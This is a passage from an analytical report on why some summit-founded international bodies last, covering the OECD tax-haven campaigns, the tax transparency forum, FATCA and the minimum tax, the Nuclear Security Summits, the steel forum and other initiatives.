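In 1996 the G7 leaders, meeting in Lyon, asked the OECD for ways to counter "harmful tax competition", according to *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (Sullivan, 2007), which draws on a book by the political scientist J.C. Sharman. The OECD's 1998 report covered both low taxes, which draw business away from countries that charge more, and secrecy, which lets people hide income that they must legally declare at home. It defined a tax haven as a place that barely taxed financial and other mobile business and also had opaque rules, refused to exchange information, or let companies register without doing anything there. Luxembourg and Switzerland, OECD members with strict bank secrecy, abstained from approving the report.

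The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) named 35 havens, including the Bahamas, Jersey, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Panama, in the same month as the FATF's first list. Six more, among them Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, stayed off the list by promising reforms in advance. The 35 had until 31 July 2001 to promise to end their harmful practices by the end of 2005. Those that refused would go on a second list and could face "defensive measures", such as special taxes on payments to them. The OECD also found 47 potentially harmful tax regimes in its own member countries, but gave those members until April 2003 to fix them.

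Twenty-five of the 35 listed jurisdictions were current or former British colonies, so they could raise the matter at a meeting of Commonwealth finance ministers. In March 2001, havens formed their own organisation to oppose the project.

### What the United States changed in 2001

Under President Clinton, the US Treasury had led the campaign against tax competition. George W. Bush's first Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, at first seemed willing to continue it, and in February 2001 he signed a G7 statement in its favour. A new lobby group, the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, then set out to change the administration's position. Anti-tax conservatives in Congress wrote to the Treasury, as did the Congressional Black Caucus, which feared for the economies of the Caribbean. On 10 May O'Neill announced that the United States would not support the campaign.

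O'Neill kept the United States in the project but wanted to narrow it. In his July 2001 *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*, he argued that low taxes were each country's own business and that the project should concentrate on letting tax offices obtain specific information on request. He cited a Cayman bank with more than 1,000 depositors, over 95% of them American according to the man who ran it. American investigators could prosecute the bank's clients only because that man cooperated.

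By then the United States had won three changes at the OECD, with support from other members. The OECD dropped the test about companies with no real activity, moved the deadline to 30 November, and agreed not to penalise havens any earlier than members with similar practices. O'Neill defended the last change as fair, and every G7 country supported it.

Many havens then promised to reform only after every other listed haven and every OECD member, including Luxembourg and Switzerland, had committed to do the same. This condition became known as the "Isle of Man clause", and in 2003 it grew to include Hong Kong and Singapore. A haven could therefore leave the list by promising reforms it might never have to make. By Sullivan's count, the project needed 990 bilateral agreements, one between each of the 30 OECD members and each of 33 cooperating havens. About 15 existed in 2007, and bank deposits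 in the Cayman Islands had tripled since the project began.

Sullivan thinks that the clause did more damage than O'Neill's announcement and that narrowing the project to information exchange may even have helped it. But the OECD had relied on a threat of joint penalties, and few havens probably took that threat seriously once the world's largest economy opposed it. The OECD later admitted that it no longer intended to carry out the threat. It had also never explained convincingly why Vanuatu should give up secrecy while Switzerland kept it. The project therefore failed for at least two reasons, and the second attempt addressed both.

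### London, Mexico and the new Global Forum

In 2008 a Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts, and the financial crisis was causing large shortfalls in government budgets. At the 2009 London summit, which also created the FSB, G20 leaders threatened economic sanctions against havens that would not cooperate. The OECD listed 42 that fell short and required each to sign 12 information-exchange treaties to comply. All 42 agreed within five days (Johannesen and Zucman 2014, *The End of Bank Secrecy?*). By the end of that year, havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

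Switzerland and Luxembourg also accepted the standard, which removed the havens' best excuse for refusing it. The standard was almost exactly what O'Neill had asked for in 2001: information about a named taxpayer, on request, with no conditions about tax rates. Leaders in 2009 had more political will than those in 2000, but they also asked for less.

Governments rebuilt a neglected body to check that havens kept their promises. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes had grown out of the first campaign and published yearly assessments from 2006, but its members had not met since 2005. According to the OECD, representatives of about 70 governments met in Mexico on 1 and 2 September 2009, just before the G20's finance ministers and leaders were due to meet. They gave the Forum a three-year mandate for peer review, and on 17 September the OECD Council made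 it a separate programme in the organisation's budget. The Forum has its own secretariat at the OECD, and countries outside the OECD can be full members.

In Mexico the members also agreed to an equal footing for all, according to BFSB's *OECD Global Forum Consolidates Tax Evasion Revolution* (2009). Havens could now help write the rules and review Germany or the United States, which neither the FATF nor the FSB allows most outsiders to do. The equality had limits, since G20 countries took ten of the 15 seats on the steering group. Still, membership rose from 91 in March 2010 to 116 in October 2012. Monaco, which was still refusing to commit itself in 2007, attended an OECD transparency conference in Montenegro with other members in October 2026, according to Brodie's *International tax transparency* (2026).

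### Ratings and their consequences

In the first reviews, assessors examined a country's laws in one phase and how its officials handled real requests in a second. They asked whether the authorities could find out who owned a company or bank account, whether they had the power to demand the records, and whether they sent the answer promptly. A country whose laws were too weak had to fix them before moving to the second phase. After both phases, each country was rated compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant overall.

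In November 2013 the Forum rated four members non-compliant: the British Virgin Islands, Cyprus, Luxembourg and the Seychelles. Luxembourg was a founding member of both the OECD and the European Union, so the rating showed that the Forum would give a rich insider a poor rating. Within two years Luxembourg had changed its practices and moved up to largely compliant.

The Forum has no sanctions of its own, but a bad rating matters because other governments use it. The European Union has kept a list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions since 2017, and a country generally needs at least a "largely compliant" rating to stay off it. EU members can deny tax deductions or charge extra tax on dealings with listed countries. The officials who rate countries therefore don't have to agree on the punishment, whereas the FATF's plenary decides both.

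### Money that moved to another haven

To test whether the treaties of 2009 brought hidden money home, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens, by depositor's country, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They could see, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks. They compared how deposits changed after a pair of countries signed a treaty with how they changed in pairs without one, allowing for lasting differences between pairs and for shocks, such as the financial crisis, that affected them all.

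A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Some of the money belonged to companies with nothing to hide, so the effect on tax evaders was probably larger, perhaps 22% if such companies owned half of the deposits. But total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the standard and its deposits fell 15%, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits rose 60%. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven with which it had no treaty.

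The 12-treaty rule had encouraged this, because a haven could stop after signing 12. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing for the countries losing tax. Requests for information were rare in any case, because officials had to know whom to ask about. The United States made only 894 from 2006 to 2010, under more than 80 treaties.

The study covers bank deposits but not shares and bonds, which made up about three quarters of foreign wealth in Switzerland. It also does not identify the true owners of accounts held through shell companies. Neither gap gives much reason to think the treaties worked better than the study found. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that one agreement covering every haven would work better than country-by-country deals.

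### Automatic exchange, and an American law

Governments moved to such an agreement a few years later, but the United States forced the issue before the G20 did. In March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report the accounts of American taxpayers every year, without waiting for a request. A bank that refuses loses 30% of many of the payments it receives from the United States, which few international banks can afford.

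Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed in 2012 to collect the data from their banks and pass it to the United States, and then decided to exchange the same information among themselves. The G20 endorsed automatic exchange as the world standard in 2013, and the OECD published the rules, called the Common Reporting Standard, in 2014. The first exchanges began in 2017. The Global Forum now reviews how members apply this standard and newer rules for crypto-assets.

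FATCA is therefore a strong alternative to the summit as an explanation for the end of bank secrecy. Banks that had to build reporting systems for American clients could no longer argue that automatic reporting was impossible, and without that law the G20 probably would not have moved so soon beyond exchanging information only on request. But FATCA helps the US tax office and does not require a Swiss bank to tell Argentina about an Argentine client. Other countries got that information through the common standard, and the Forum's members were already used to inspecting one another. The United States has never joined the standard, so it sends less information abroad than it receives.

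Studies of automatic exchange find larger or more widespread effects than the treaties had. O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, in a 2019 OECD working paper, associated it with an average fall of 22% in foreigners' deposits in international financial centres. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found a smaller fall, of just over a tenth, and signs that some of the money had moved to the United States. So depositors were still shifting money to places outside the agreement, but far fewer such places remained, and the most important was the United States, whose own law had started the process. Neither study could measure how much of the money its owners began to declare.

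The OECD's *Who we are* credits tax transparency with uncovering at least €135 billion in extra revenue since 2009, or roughly €8 billion a year. About €48 billion of the total was in developing countries. Tax offices would have found some of this money anyway, but the figure leaves out tax from people who started paying because they expected to be caught.

### The American exemption from the minimum tax

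Low tax rates, which O'Neill had taken off the agenda, came back in 2021. More than 130 governments, working through a group run by the OECD and the G20 called the Inclusive Framework, agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they earn profits. A government could not protect its companies by staying out, because other countries could collect the shortfall. The country where a company earns the profit can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can do so under the "undertaxed profits rule".

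The United States objected to this in particular, and Congress prepared to retaliate with section 899, a proposed provision that would have raised taxes on American income earned by people and companies from countries whose taxes Washington considered discriminatory. On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement that exempted American groups from both backup rules, and called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the deal. The Senate dropped the provision.

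The Inclusive Framework, which then had 147 members, approved the exemption on 5 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), the official reason is that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Other countries can qualify if their tax systems meet the criteria, but the accounting network RSM noted that only the United States did on the day of the agreement.

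American companies still owe domestic top-up taxes wherever a government charges them, and other members secured a renewed commitment that those taxes come first. As a result, Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the minimum tax, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). The OECD had named Guernsey and Jersey as tax havens in 2000.

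In 2001 American opposition weakened the project for everyone. By 2025 many countries had passed minimum-tax laws and were collecting revenue, so it was easier to exempt the United States than to start again. The backup rules were supposed to make staying out pointless. They may have kept smaller countries in, but they provoked a threat from the United States that the rest of the G7 was unwilling to face.

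The exemption could still weaken the agreement. If a French group and an American group earn the same profit in a country without a top-up tax, the French group must now pay up to 15%, while the American group owes only what US law requires. French companies therefore have good reason to ask their government for the same treatment, as European banks did when the United States delayed Basel III.

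## Which other summit initiatives lasted, and which faded?

The FATF, the FSB and the tax forum all survived, so looking only at them would overstate how good summits are at founding organisations. The table below adds eight other initiatives. Some came from the G7 or the G20, some from the G8 (the G7 plus Russia, which took part until 2014), and one was a separate series of summits on a single subject. Groups that soon stopped meeting rarely left enough documents to trace, so the eight are not a random sample.

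| Initiative | Founding decision | Task | Host and staff | Status in 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | G7 governments, April 1987 | Limit exports of missile technology | No secretariat; French foreign ministry circulates papers | Active, 35 members | Members apply the rules through their own export licences |
| Digital Opportunity Task Force | G8, Okinawa, July 2000 | Plan for spreading internet access | World Bank and UN Development Programme | Ended June 2002 | It finished its assignment |
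| Global Fund | G8, Genoa, July 2001, after UN backing | Pay for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria | Its own staff in Geneva | Active | Its own money and legal identity |
| Counter-Terrorism Action Group | G8, Evian, June 2003 | Coordinate aid against terrorism | The G8 presidency of the year | Faded, with no clear end date | Weak results and no staff |
| Energy efficiency partnership (IPEEC) | G8 and partners, June 2008 | Share policies on saving energy | Secretariat at the International Energy Agency | Closed December 2019; successor since 2021 | Members let its terms run out |
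| Nuclear Security Summits | First summit, April 2010 | Protect nuclear material from theft | Host governments and leaders' representatives | Ended April 2016 | Tired leaders and a Russian boycott |
| Global Infrastructure Hub | G20, 2014 | Share knowledge on building infrastructure | Its own company in Australia | Closed 2024; work moved to the World Bank | Repeated need for renewal |
| Steel forum | G20, Hangzhou, September 2016 | Reduce excess steelmaking capacity | OECD | Active without China | China refused to extend it in 2019 |

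### Two projects from Okinawa

In July 2000, G8 leaders meeting in Okinawa, Japan, discussed two ideas for helping poorer countries. One became a task force that lasted two years, and the other became an organisation that has lasted more than twenty.

The first was the Digital Opportunity Task Force, or DOT Force. Leaders asked it to report to their next meeting on how to bridge "the international information and knowledge divide" (G8 Research Group, *G8 Compliance Report*, 2001). It brought together 43 teams from governments, companies, non-profit groups and international organisations (Rao, *Digital Opportunities for All*, 2001). Its report came out in May 2001, and that July the Genoa summit turned it into a plan with nine priorities, each with its own team.

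In June 2002, in time for the next summit at Kananaskis in Canada, the DOT Force (2002) published a report card on itself that described its mix of members as a model for other initiatives. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, in *From Genoa 2001 to Kananaskis 2002*, gave it an A. The grade measured one year's progress on the plan, which is much easier to achieve than narrowing the digital divide. The task force then stopped work.

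The FATF continued after its first report because its members had not yet carried out their own rules. The DOT Force's plan consisted mainly of projects to help other countries, so there was no comparable list of rules to check members against, and nobody had a strong reason to ask for another term.

The second idea was a fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. According to the Global Fund, African leaders and a special session of the UN General Assembly took it up in 2001, and the G8 endorsed it at Genoa. Nearly 40 representatives of donors, developing countries, charities, companies and the UN then designed the organisation in three meetings, according to the Fund's archived page *Transitional Working Group*. They chose a foundation under Swiss law with a secretariat in Geneva. The WHO reports that its board first met on 28 and 29 January 2002.

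The Global Fund became independent of the summits almost at once, and no later G8 host had to renew it. It has its own staff, and grant recipients sit on its board alongside donors. It still needs governments to replenish it every few years, so a large donor can shrink it by giving less. The G8 deserves only part of the credit for founding it, since Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, had championed the idea.

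### A group with no staff

The G8 leaders created a Counter-Terrorism Action Group at Evian, France, in June 2003 to build political will and coordinate the help that donors gave other countries. They wanted a first meeting by 15 July, according to the G8 Research Group's *2003 Evian Interim Compliance Report* (2004). The group met in Paris on 2 July, with Australia and Switzerland as guests, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs.

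The group met its first deadline but had little else to keep it on task. Rosand (2009) concluded in *The G8's Counterterrorism Action Group* that it had performed unevenly and largely failed to meet its goals. Rosand suggested separating the group from the G8, admitting more countries and widening its scope beyond security. Both that brief and a longer study six months later by the Global Center on Cooperative Security still considered the group the best available place for donors to coordinate.

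In 2011 governments launched a similar new body, the Global Counterterrorism Forum (GCTF), which is independent of the G8 and describes itself as "small, nimble, inclusive, and consensus-based". Egypt and the European Union now chair it, according to the GCTF. No formal decision seems to have transferred the old group's work to it.

The FATF already had an organisation in place when it took on terrorist financing, but the Action Group had to rely on whichever officials that year's G8 presidency could spare.

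### An expired partnership and a relocated hub

The International Partnership for Energy Efficiency Cooperation (IPEEC) had much more structure. The G8 countries, China, India, South Korea and the European Commission decided to create it in June 2008. Its members signed terms of reference in 2009 and a separate memorandum under which the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris hosted its secretariat, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 30 November 2009* (2009).

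IPEEC's terms ran for ten years. In February 2019 its members extended them by seven months, to 31 December, according to the Council of the European Union. The extension would be legally binding on the EU, so EU governments had to agree on a formal position even for that short period. IPEEC closed at the end of the year.

IPEEC's successor, the Energy Efficiency Hub, opened in the same building nearly two years later. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency Hub launched to boost cooperation on world's 'first fuel'* lists 16 founding members, including the United States, China and Russia. India and Italy, which had helped found IPEEC, were not among them. Members evidently still wanted to compare policies, but not enough to keep IPEEC open until the Hub was ready. Being hosted by the IEA may have weakened IPEEC, because the IEA also worked on energy efficiency and governments could go to it directly.

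The Global Infrastructure Hub (GI Hub) had its own legal identity from the start. The G20 created it in 2014 to share knowledge about roads, power lines and other public works, and to bring governments and private investors together. It was a non-profit company under Australian law, according to the GI Hub. But its mandate came from the G20, which had to extend it several times, most recently in 2021.

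By the GI Hub's own account, a 2023 review found it valuable and recommended a permanent home where it could work "without a need to periodically renew its G20 mandate". In April 2024 its work moved to a trust fund that the World Bank administers, with money from Saudi Arabia, and the Australian company shut down. The World Bank kept the Hub's main data product, the Infrastructure Monitor (World Bank, 2024). Some of the Hub's work therefore continued without needing G20 renewal, but the G20 countries gave up a body of their own.

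### The steel forum without China

Steel mills can make far more steel than the world buys, and governments that subsidise them push the losses onto mills elsewhere. At their September 2016 summit in Hangzhou, China, the G20 leaders called for a forum to address the problem with the OECD's help. The Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity started that December with a three-year term.

China makes about half of the world's steel, and Washington and Brussels complained that its output kept rising despite its promises to cut capacity. China refused to extend the forum when ministers met in October 2019. Its commerce ministry argued that a slump in demand after the 2008 crisis had caused the excess capacity and that the burden should not fall on China alone, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global steel forum scrapped*.

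The G20 had set up the forum by consensus and for a fixed term, so China could leave by withholding its consent to an extension, without denouncing an agreement or breaking a rule. The FATF's open-ended mandate protects it from the same manoeuvre.

Most of the other members carried on without China, and the forum still meets. But its members have little power over excess steel capacity. In 2023, the world had 551 million tonnes of it, more than the 478 million tonnes of steel the forum's members produced, according to Recycling Today's *OECD forum continues steel overcapacity watch*. In 2025, China exported a record 131 million tonnes of steel, more than the EU produced, according to the OECD's *Steel excess capacity continues to weigh on global markets* (2026). The OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying* projects excess capacity of 745 million tonnes by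 2028.

The forum has become a way for the remaining members to prepare a common response. Ministers who met in Gqeberha, South Africa, on 10 October 2025 blamed excess capacity on policies in "non-GFSEC economies" (countries outside the forum), according to GFSEC's *Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity Ministerial Statement* (2025). They told officials to draft a framework for joint action and agree on its key elements by June 2026, according to the OECD's *Excess capacity-driven steel exports' surge needs urgent action* (2025). Such a framework could help members coordinate tariffs, but that is far from the original aim of getting the largest producer to cut capacity.

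### Missile rules with no secretariat

The Missile Technology Control Regime is the oldest of the eight and has the least organisational structure. The G7 governments announced it in April 1987 after several years of talks between officials, so the G7 created it, but not through a summit statement. Its members agree on a list of missile parts and technology and on guidelines for exporting them. They are meant to refuse almost all exports of complete missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

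The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no secretariat. The French foreign ministry circulates its papers, and members' diplomats meet in Paris every month, according to the MTCR. Each year, one of its 35 members hosts a plenary and chairs the regime until the next one. The first plenary was in Italy in September 1988. Russia kept the chair for months after invading Ukraine, then handed it to Switzerland in October 2022, Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland replaces Russia as chair of ballistic missile body*.

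The regime can do without staff because each government already has an office that licenses arms exports. That office checks exports against the shared list and controls them under national law. Nobody has to inspect other members, collect dues or write long reports. A government also has a commercial reason to stay, since it gives up fewer sales if its competitors refuse the same customers.

The regime's survival is weak evidence of its authority, because its guidelines aren't binding and members interpret them for themselves. In January 2025, President Biden told American agencies to apply them more flexibly to some exports of the largest systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. The only change to the control list in April 2024 was to a technical note on iron alloys, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.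 That may mean the list needed little work, or that Russia and Western members could agree on little else.

### What leaders pledged at the Nuclear Security Summits

Unlike the seven initiatives above, the Nuclear Security Summits repeatedly brought leaders together to discuss a single subject, with four summits in six years.

Making a nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either is probably beyond any terrorist group, so the best defence is to stop terrorists from stealing them. At one time, more than 50 countries held such material, some of it in poorly guarded university reactors. No binding international rules covered how they protected it at home, and no inspectors checked. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material covered mainly material in transit between countries. In 2005 governments had agreed to amend it to cover storage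 and use, but too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

President Barack Obama proposed a summit on nuclear security in Prague in April 2009 and hosted it in Washington a year later. South Korea hosted the second in 2012, the Netherlands the third in 2014 and the United States the last in 2016. The organisers thought that nearly 200 leaders would be too many, so they invited countries from different regions and with different views on nuclear weapons. Over the four summits, 53 countries took part.

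The first summit set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The organisers also expected each leader to bring a specific pledge, which they called a "house gift". In 2010, 29 countries made more than 50 of these pledges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Canada, Chile and Ukraine promised to give up their highly enriched uranium, and Mexico promised to convert a research reactor to a safer fuel. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling or employees who might help thieves. Both kinds of pledge let leaders go further than the communiqué, which needed everyone's consent.

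The fullest review of the nuclear security summits, Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018), found that countries had made more than 935 commitments by the end, or about 18 each.

### How anyone knew whether leaders kept their promises

The Nuclear Security Summits had no secretariat and no peer review of their own. By 2012 the participants had failed to agree even on a common form for reporting what they had done, according to *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (2012), a paper for the US-Korea Institute. Each government described its progress in its own way, in a statement or a national report to the next summit. Two American non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, collected these accounts and published regular assessments.

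This meant outsiders had to rely on what governments chose to disclose, and a government could present as a gift something it had already planned to do. But holding a summit every two years gave officials a deadline, because no leader wanted to arrive with nothing to report.

The physical results are the strongest evidence that the method worked. At least eight participating countries got rid of all their weapons-usable material during the summit years. South America, Southeast Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe became free of highly enriched uranium. Russia helped by taking back uranium that the Soviet Union had supplied. The number of countries holding weapons-usable material had fallen from more than 50 to 22 by 2018, although the decline began long before 2010. Ratifications of the 2005 amendment rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, the year it took effect.

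### Why the series ended

Russia announced in November 2014 that it would not attend the 2016 summit. It argued that the meetings duplicated the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, and gave host countries a privileged position, according to the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Vladimir Putin later complained that Russia had been invited to help draft only one of the summit's five action plans, Reif and Horner (2016) reported in *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*. Relations with Washington had also collapsed in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea. The boycott left the summit without the country that holds the world's largest stock of nuclear material.

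Other leaders were tired of the series too. Laura Holgate, formerly the chief American negotiator for the summits, wrote in the review by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that "summit fatigue" clearly drove the decision to stop. Obama was also in his last year in office. The organisers had meant to strengthen existing institutions and never planned a new one. In their final communiqué, published by the Obama administration as *Joint Statement—Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), leaders declared the end of the process "in this format", leaving room for another.

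### What the IAEA and the Contact Group inherited

The leaders divided the work among five existing bodies: the IAEA, the UN, Interpol, the Global Partnership (a G8 programme against weapons of mass destruction) and the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia led together. Each body received an action plan for its members to carry out voluntarily.

The plan for the IAEA was the longest, but the leaders had no authority over the agency. It has its own board and a much larger membership, including Iran, which was not invited to the summits. Trevor Findlay's Belfer Center paper *The Nuclear Security Summit and the IAEA* notes that the agency received no new powers and no specific new money, and calls the plan "more wish list than action plan". The agency's security work also covers only civilian material, and the other four-fifths of the world's stock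 is military.

The IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security were supposed to replace the summits as a place for leaders' promises. Attendance was good, with 34 ministers in 2013, 47 in 2016 and a record 53 in 2020 (Roth 2024, *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*). But the American effort to get countries to bring new pledges to the conferences, as they had to the summits, largely failed. The conferences worked by consensus on a single text, so any member could veto it. In 2024 Iran vetoed the text over a passage on gender diversity, and the ministers ended without a declaration for the first time.

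The chairs, Australia and Kazakhstan, issued the text as their own statement instead, and most countries endorsed it. Roth thinks this let the chairs be bolder, for example by warning about military attacks on nuclear plants. The statement also supports another conference in 2028.

Thirty-nine governments, Interpol and the UN set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group under the Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016) to keep the leaders' representatives in touch. Senior officials were to meet once a year beside the IAEA's General Conference and check that countries were keeping their promises, and they could recommend another summit. Canada led the group first, then Jordan. By 2020 the group was struggling to find new leaders, according to Roth. Holgate (2025) calls it "moribund" in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear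 Materials and Facilities*. It had a mandate but no staff, and its officials no longer had a leaders' meeting to prepare for.

The Global Initiative stopped work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made joint American and Russian leadership impossible, and other countries formed a new forum in its place. The Global Partnership shifted its attention to chemical and biological weapons.

### What was lost

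NTI scores countries' nuclear security in a regular index. In the 2020 edition, it found that progress had slowed sharply over the previous two years, after substantial improvement between 2012 and 2018, and attributed the slowdown partly to the end of the summits (Holgate, 2020). In the next edition, it found for the first time in the index's history that security was getting worse among countries with nuclear material or facilities (NTI, 2023).

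The pandemic and the war in Ukraine explain some of the later decline, but they can't explain most of the earlier slowdown, which began before either. The improvement continued for about two years after the last summit, probably because governments were still finishing what they had promised.

Other measures also show a decline. The IAEA sent only three teams in 2024 to review how countries protect their nuclear sites, down from five or six a year before the pandemic. Summit participants had turned 11 of their joint pledges into IAEA documents that any country could sign, but in the five years to mid-2025, only one of these, on employees who might help thieves, gained new signatories. Holgate wrote as early as 2018 that many officials seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged.

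The results that needed no further attention lasted better. Countries that shipped out their uranium have not taken it back. The amended treaty still binds the states that ratified it, and more are joining. South Africa, which had often been sceptical of stronger nuclear security and is one of the last countries with civilian highly enriched uranium, ratified the treaty in 2024, eight years after the final summit.

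## What separates the bodies that lasted from those that did not?

Five bodies that began at or around summits have lasted: the FATF, the FSB, the tax transparency forum, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Global Fund. Seven others ended or stalled: the Financial Stability Forum, the first campaign against tax havens, the DOT Force, the G8's Counter-Terrorism Action Group, the energy efficiency partnership IPEEC, the Nuclear Security Summits and the Global Infrastructure Hub. The steel forum falls between the two groups because it still meets but has lost China, the largest producer.

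Eight conditions might explain the difference.

| Condition | Lasting bodies that met it | Lasting bodies that did not | Ended or stalled despite meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis that leaders felt | FSB, tax forum, Global Fund | Missile regime; FATF until 2001 | Financial Stability Forum, Action Group |
| A narrow first task | FATF, tax forum, missile regime, Global Fund | FSB | DOT Force, IPEEC, nuclear summits |
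| A host or funder with staff | FATF, FSB, tax forum, Global Fund | Missile regime | Financial Stability Forum, IPEEC, Infrastructure Hub |
| National agencies able to carry out decisions | FATF, FSB, tax forum, missile regime | Global Fund, which pays for projects instead | Financial Stability Forum, nuclear summits |
| Regular review of members | FATF, FSB, tax forum | Missile regime, Global Fund | First tax campaign, in a weak form |
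| A cost for outsiders | FATF; tax forum, mostly through other governments | FSB, missile regime, Global Fund | Financial Stability Forum, briefly in 2000 |
| A way in for newcomers | FATF, tax forum, missile regime, Global Fund | FSB, whose regional groups only advise | IPEEC, nuclear summits |
| Backing from the largest economies | All five, to varying degrees | None | DOT Force, IPEEC, Infrastructure Hub |

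### Conditions that the failures also met

Leaders create new bodies in response to a crisis, but the crisis doesn't keep those bodies going. The Asian financial crisis produced the Financial Stability Forum, which did little to prevent the next financial crisis. The Missile Technology Control Regime came out of several years of quiet talks and has lasted almost forty years.

Bodies that lasted and bodies that did not both met early deadlines. The FATF had nine months to write its first report and finished on time. The DOT Force also finished on time, and the Counter-Terrorism Action Group met before its first deadline. What the officials produced mattered more. The FATF wrote rules that its own members were not following, while the DOT Force wrote a list of projects.

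A host makes a body cheap to run but can sometimes make it easier to close. IPEEC's members could let it lapse without losing much because its host worked on the same subject. The Financial Stability Forum had the same generous host as the FSB, but its members chose not to use more of the host's money.

Market pressure has a clearer effect on a body's authority than on its survival. Morse found that the FATF's lists spread its rules because banks reacted to them. The FSB has almost nothing comparable and has survived, though countries that ignore its standards face few consequences.

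### What the lasting bodies have in common

All five bodies that lasted have someone who can act between summits. Bank supervisors, tax offices and export licensing offices carry out the decisions of four of them, using powers they already had under national law. The fifth, the Global Fund, has money to spend. The Action Group, by contrast, depended on whichever officials the G8 presidency could spare, and the Infrastructure Hub could only offer knowledge to governments that wanted it.

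The Financial Stability Forum shows that capable agencies are not enough to make a body last. Its members ran the world's most powerful central banks and supervisors, but they had made no commitments. Its successor, the Financial Stability Board, has largely the same kinds of members, who also make commitments and undergo reviews.

Regular review best separates the rule-writing bodies that lasted from those that did not. Three of the four survivors have it, and the failures had at most a weak version, such as the yearly assessments that the OECD published while the tax forum's members were not meeting. Reviews help a body last because they leave a list of unfinished work and because a country that has just been reviewed wants its neighbours to be reviewed too. The missile regime, the fourth survivor, has lasted without reviews because export applications keep its members' licensing offices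 busy.

It is hard to know how much the reviews themselves helped bodies last. Governments may accept reviews only on subjects they already care about, in which case the reviews are partly a sign of existing commitment.

The United States still belongs to all five lasting bodies, but several kept it by letting it opt out of particular rules. It has stayed out of automatic tax exchange, won an exemption from parts of the minimum tax and left the last bank capital rules unfinished, so "steady backing" overstates its support. The steel forum, by contrast, asked China for something it objected to and had nothing else to offer.

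Losing a large member doesn't always end an organisation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) concludes that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, but that the exit of a region's dominant power can also prompt reform or bring countries back. One more nuclear summit took place after Russia pulled out, and the boycott was only one of the reasons the summits stopped.

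### What larger counts show

Political scientists have also studied the survival of large numbers of organisations, mostly treaty-based ones. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 created since 1815 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average. About a fifth of them ended within ten years of their founding, and half within twenty.

Members dissolved 58 of these organisations, replaced 61 with a successor, merged 40 into other bodies and let 48 fall into disuse. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. Most treaties have no end date, but summit mandates often do. IPEEC closed when its mandate ended, and China left the steel forum when that forum's mandate ran out. The FATF also had an end date for thirty years, but ministers kept extending it, so expiry dates mainly threaten bodies that few governments want to keep.

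International organisations ended most often in periods of upheaval. About a quarter of those in existence disappeared in the 1930s and more than that in the 1940s. The rate was 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) argues that external shocks are a leading immediate cause, and that organisations that are new, small or lack a central structure are the most likely to end. Germany withdrew from several European river commissions in November 1936. The commissions for the Elbe and the Oder never met again, but the one for the Rhine still exists.

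Working on a technical subject seems to help an organisation survive. Of the 19 technical organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War, the war ended only two, against six of the ten economic ones. The organisations that survived the war also had more members, 14 on average against seven. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns against reading too much into size, because successful organisations attract members. The same caution applies to the tax forum, since most of its 174 members joined after it had shown that it mattered.

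Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, looked for design features that predict whether an organisation survives. Of the 150 organisations they sampled, 89 were still going in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new body and nine had become part of another. They then used a standard method from medical research to estimate how each feature changed the risk of death in any given year.

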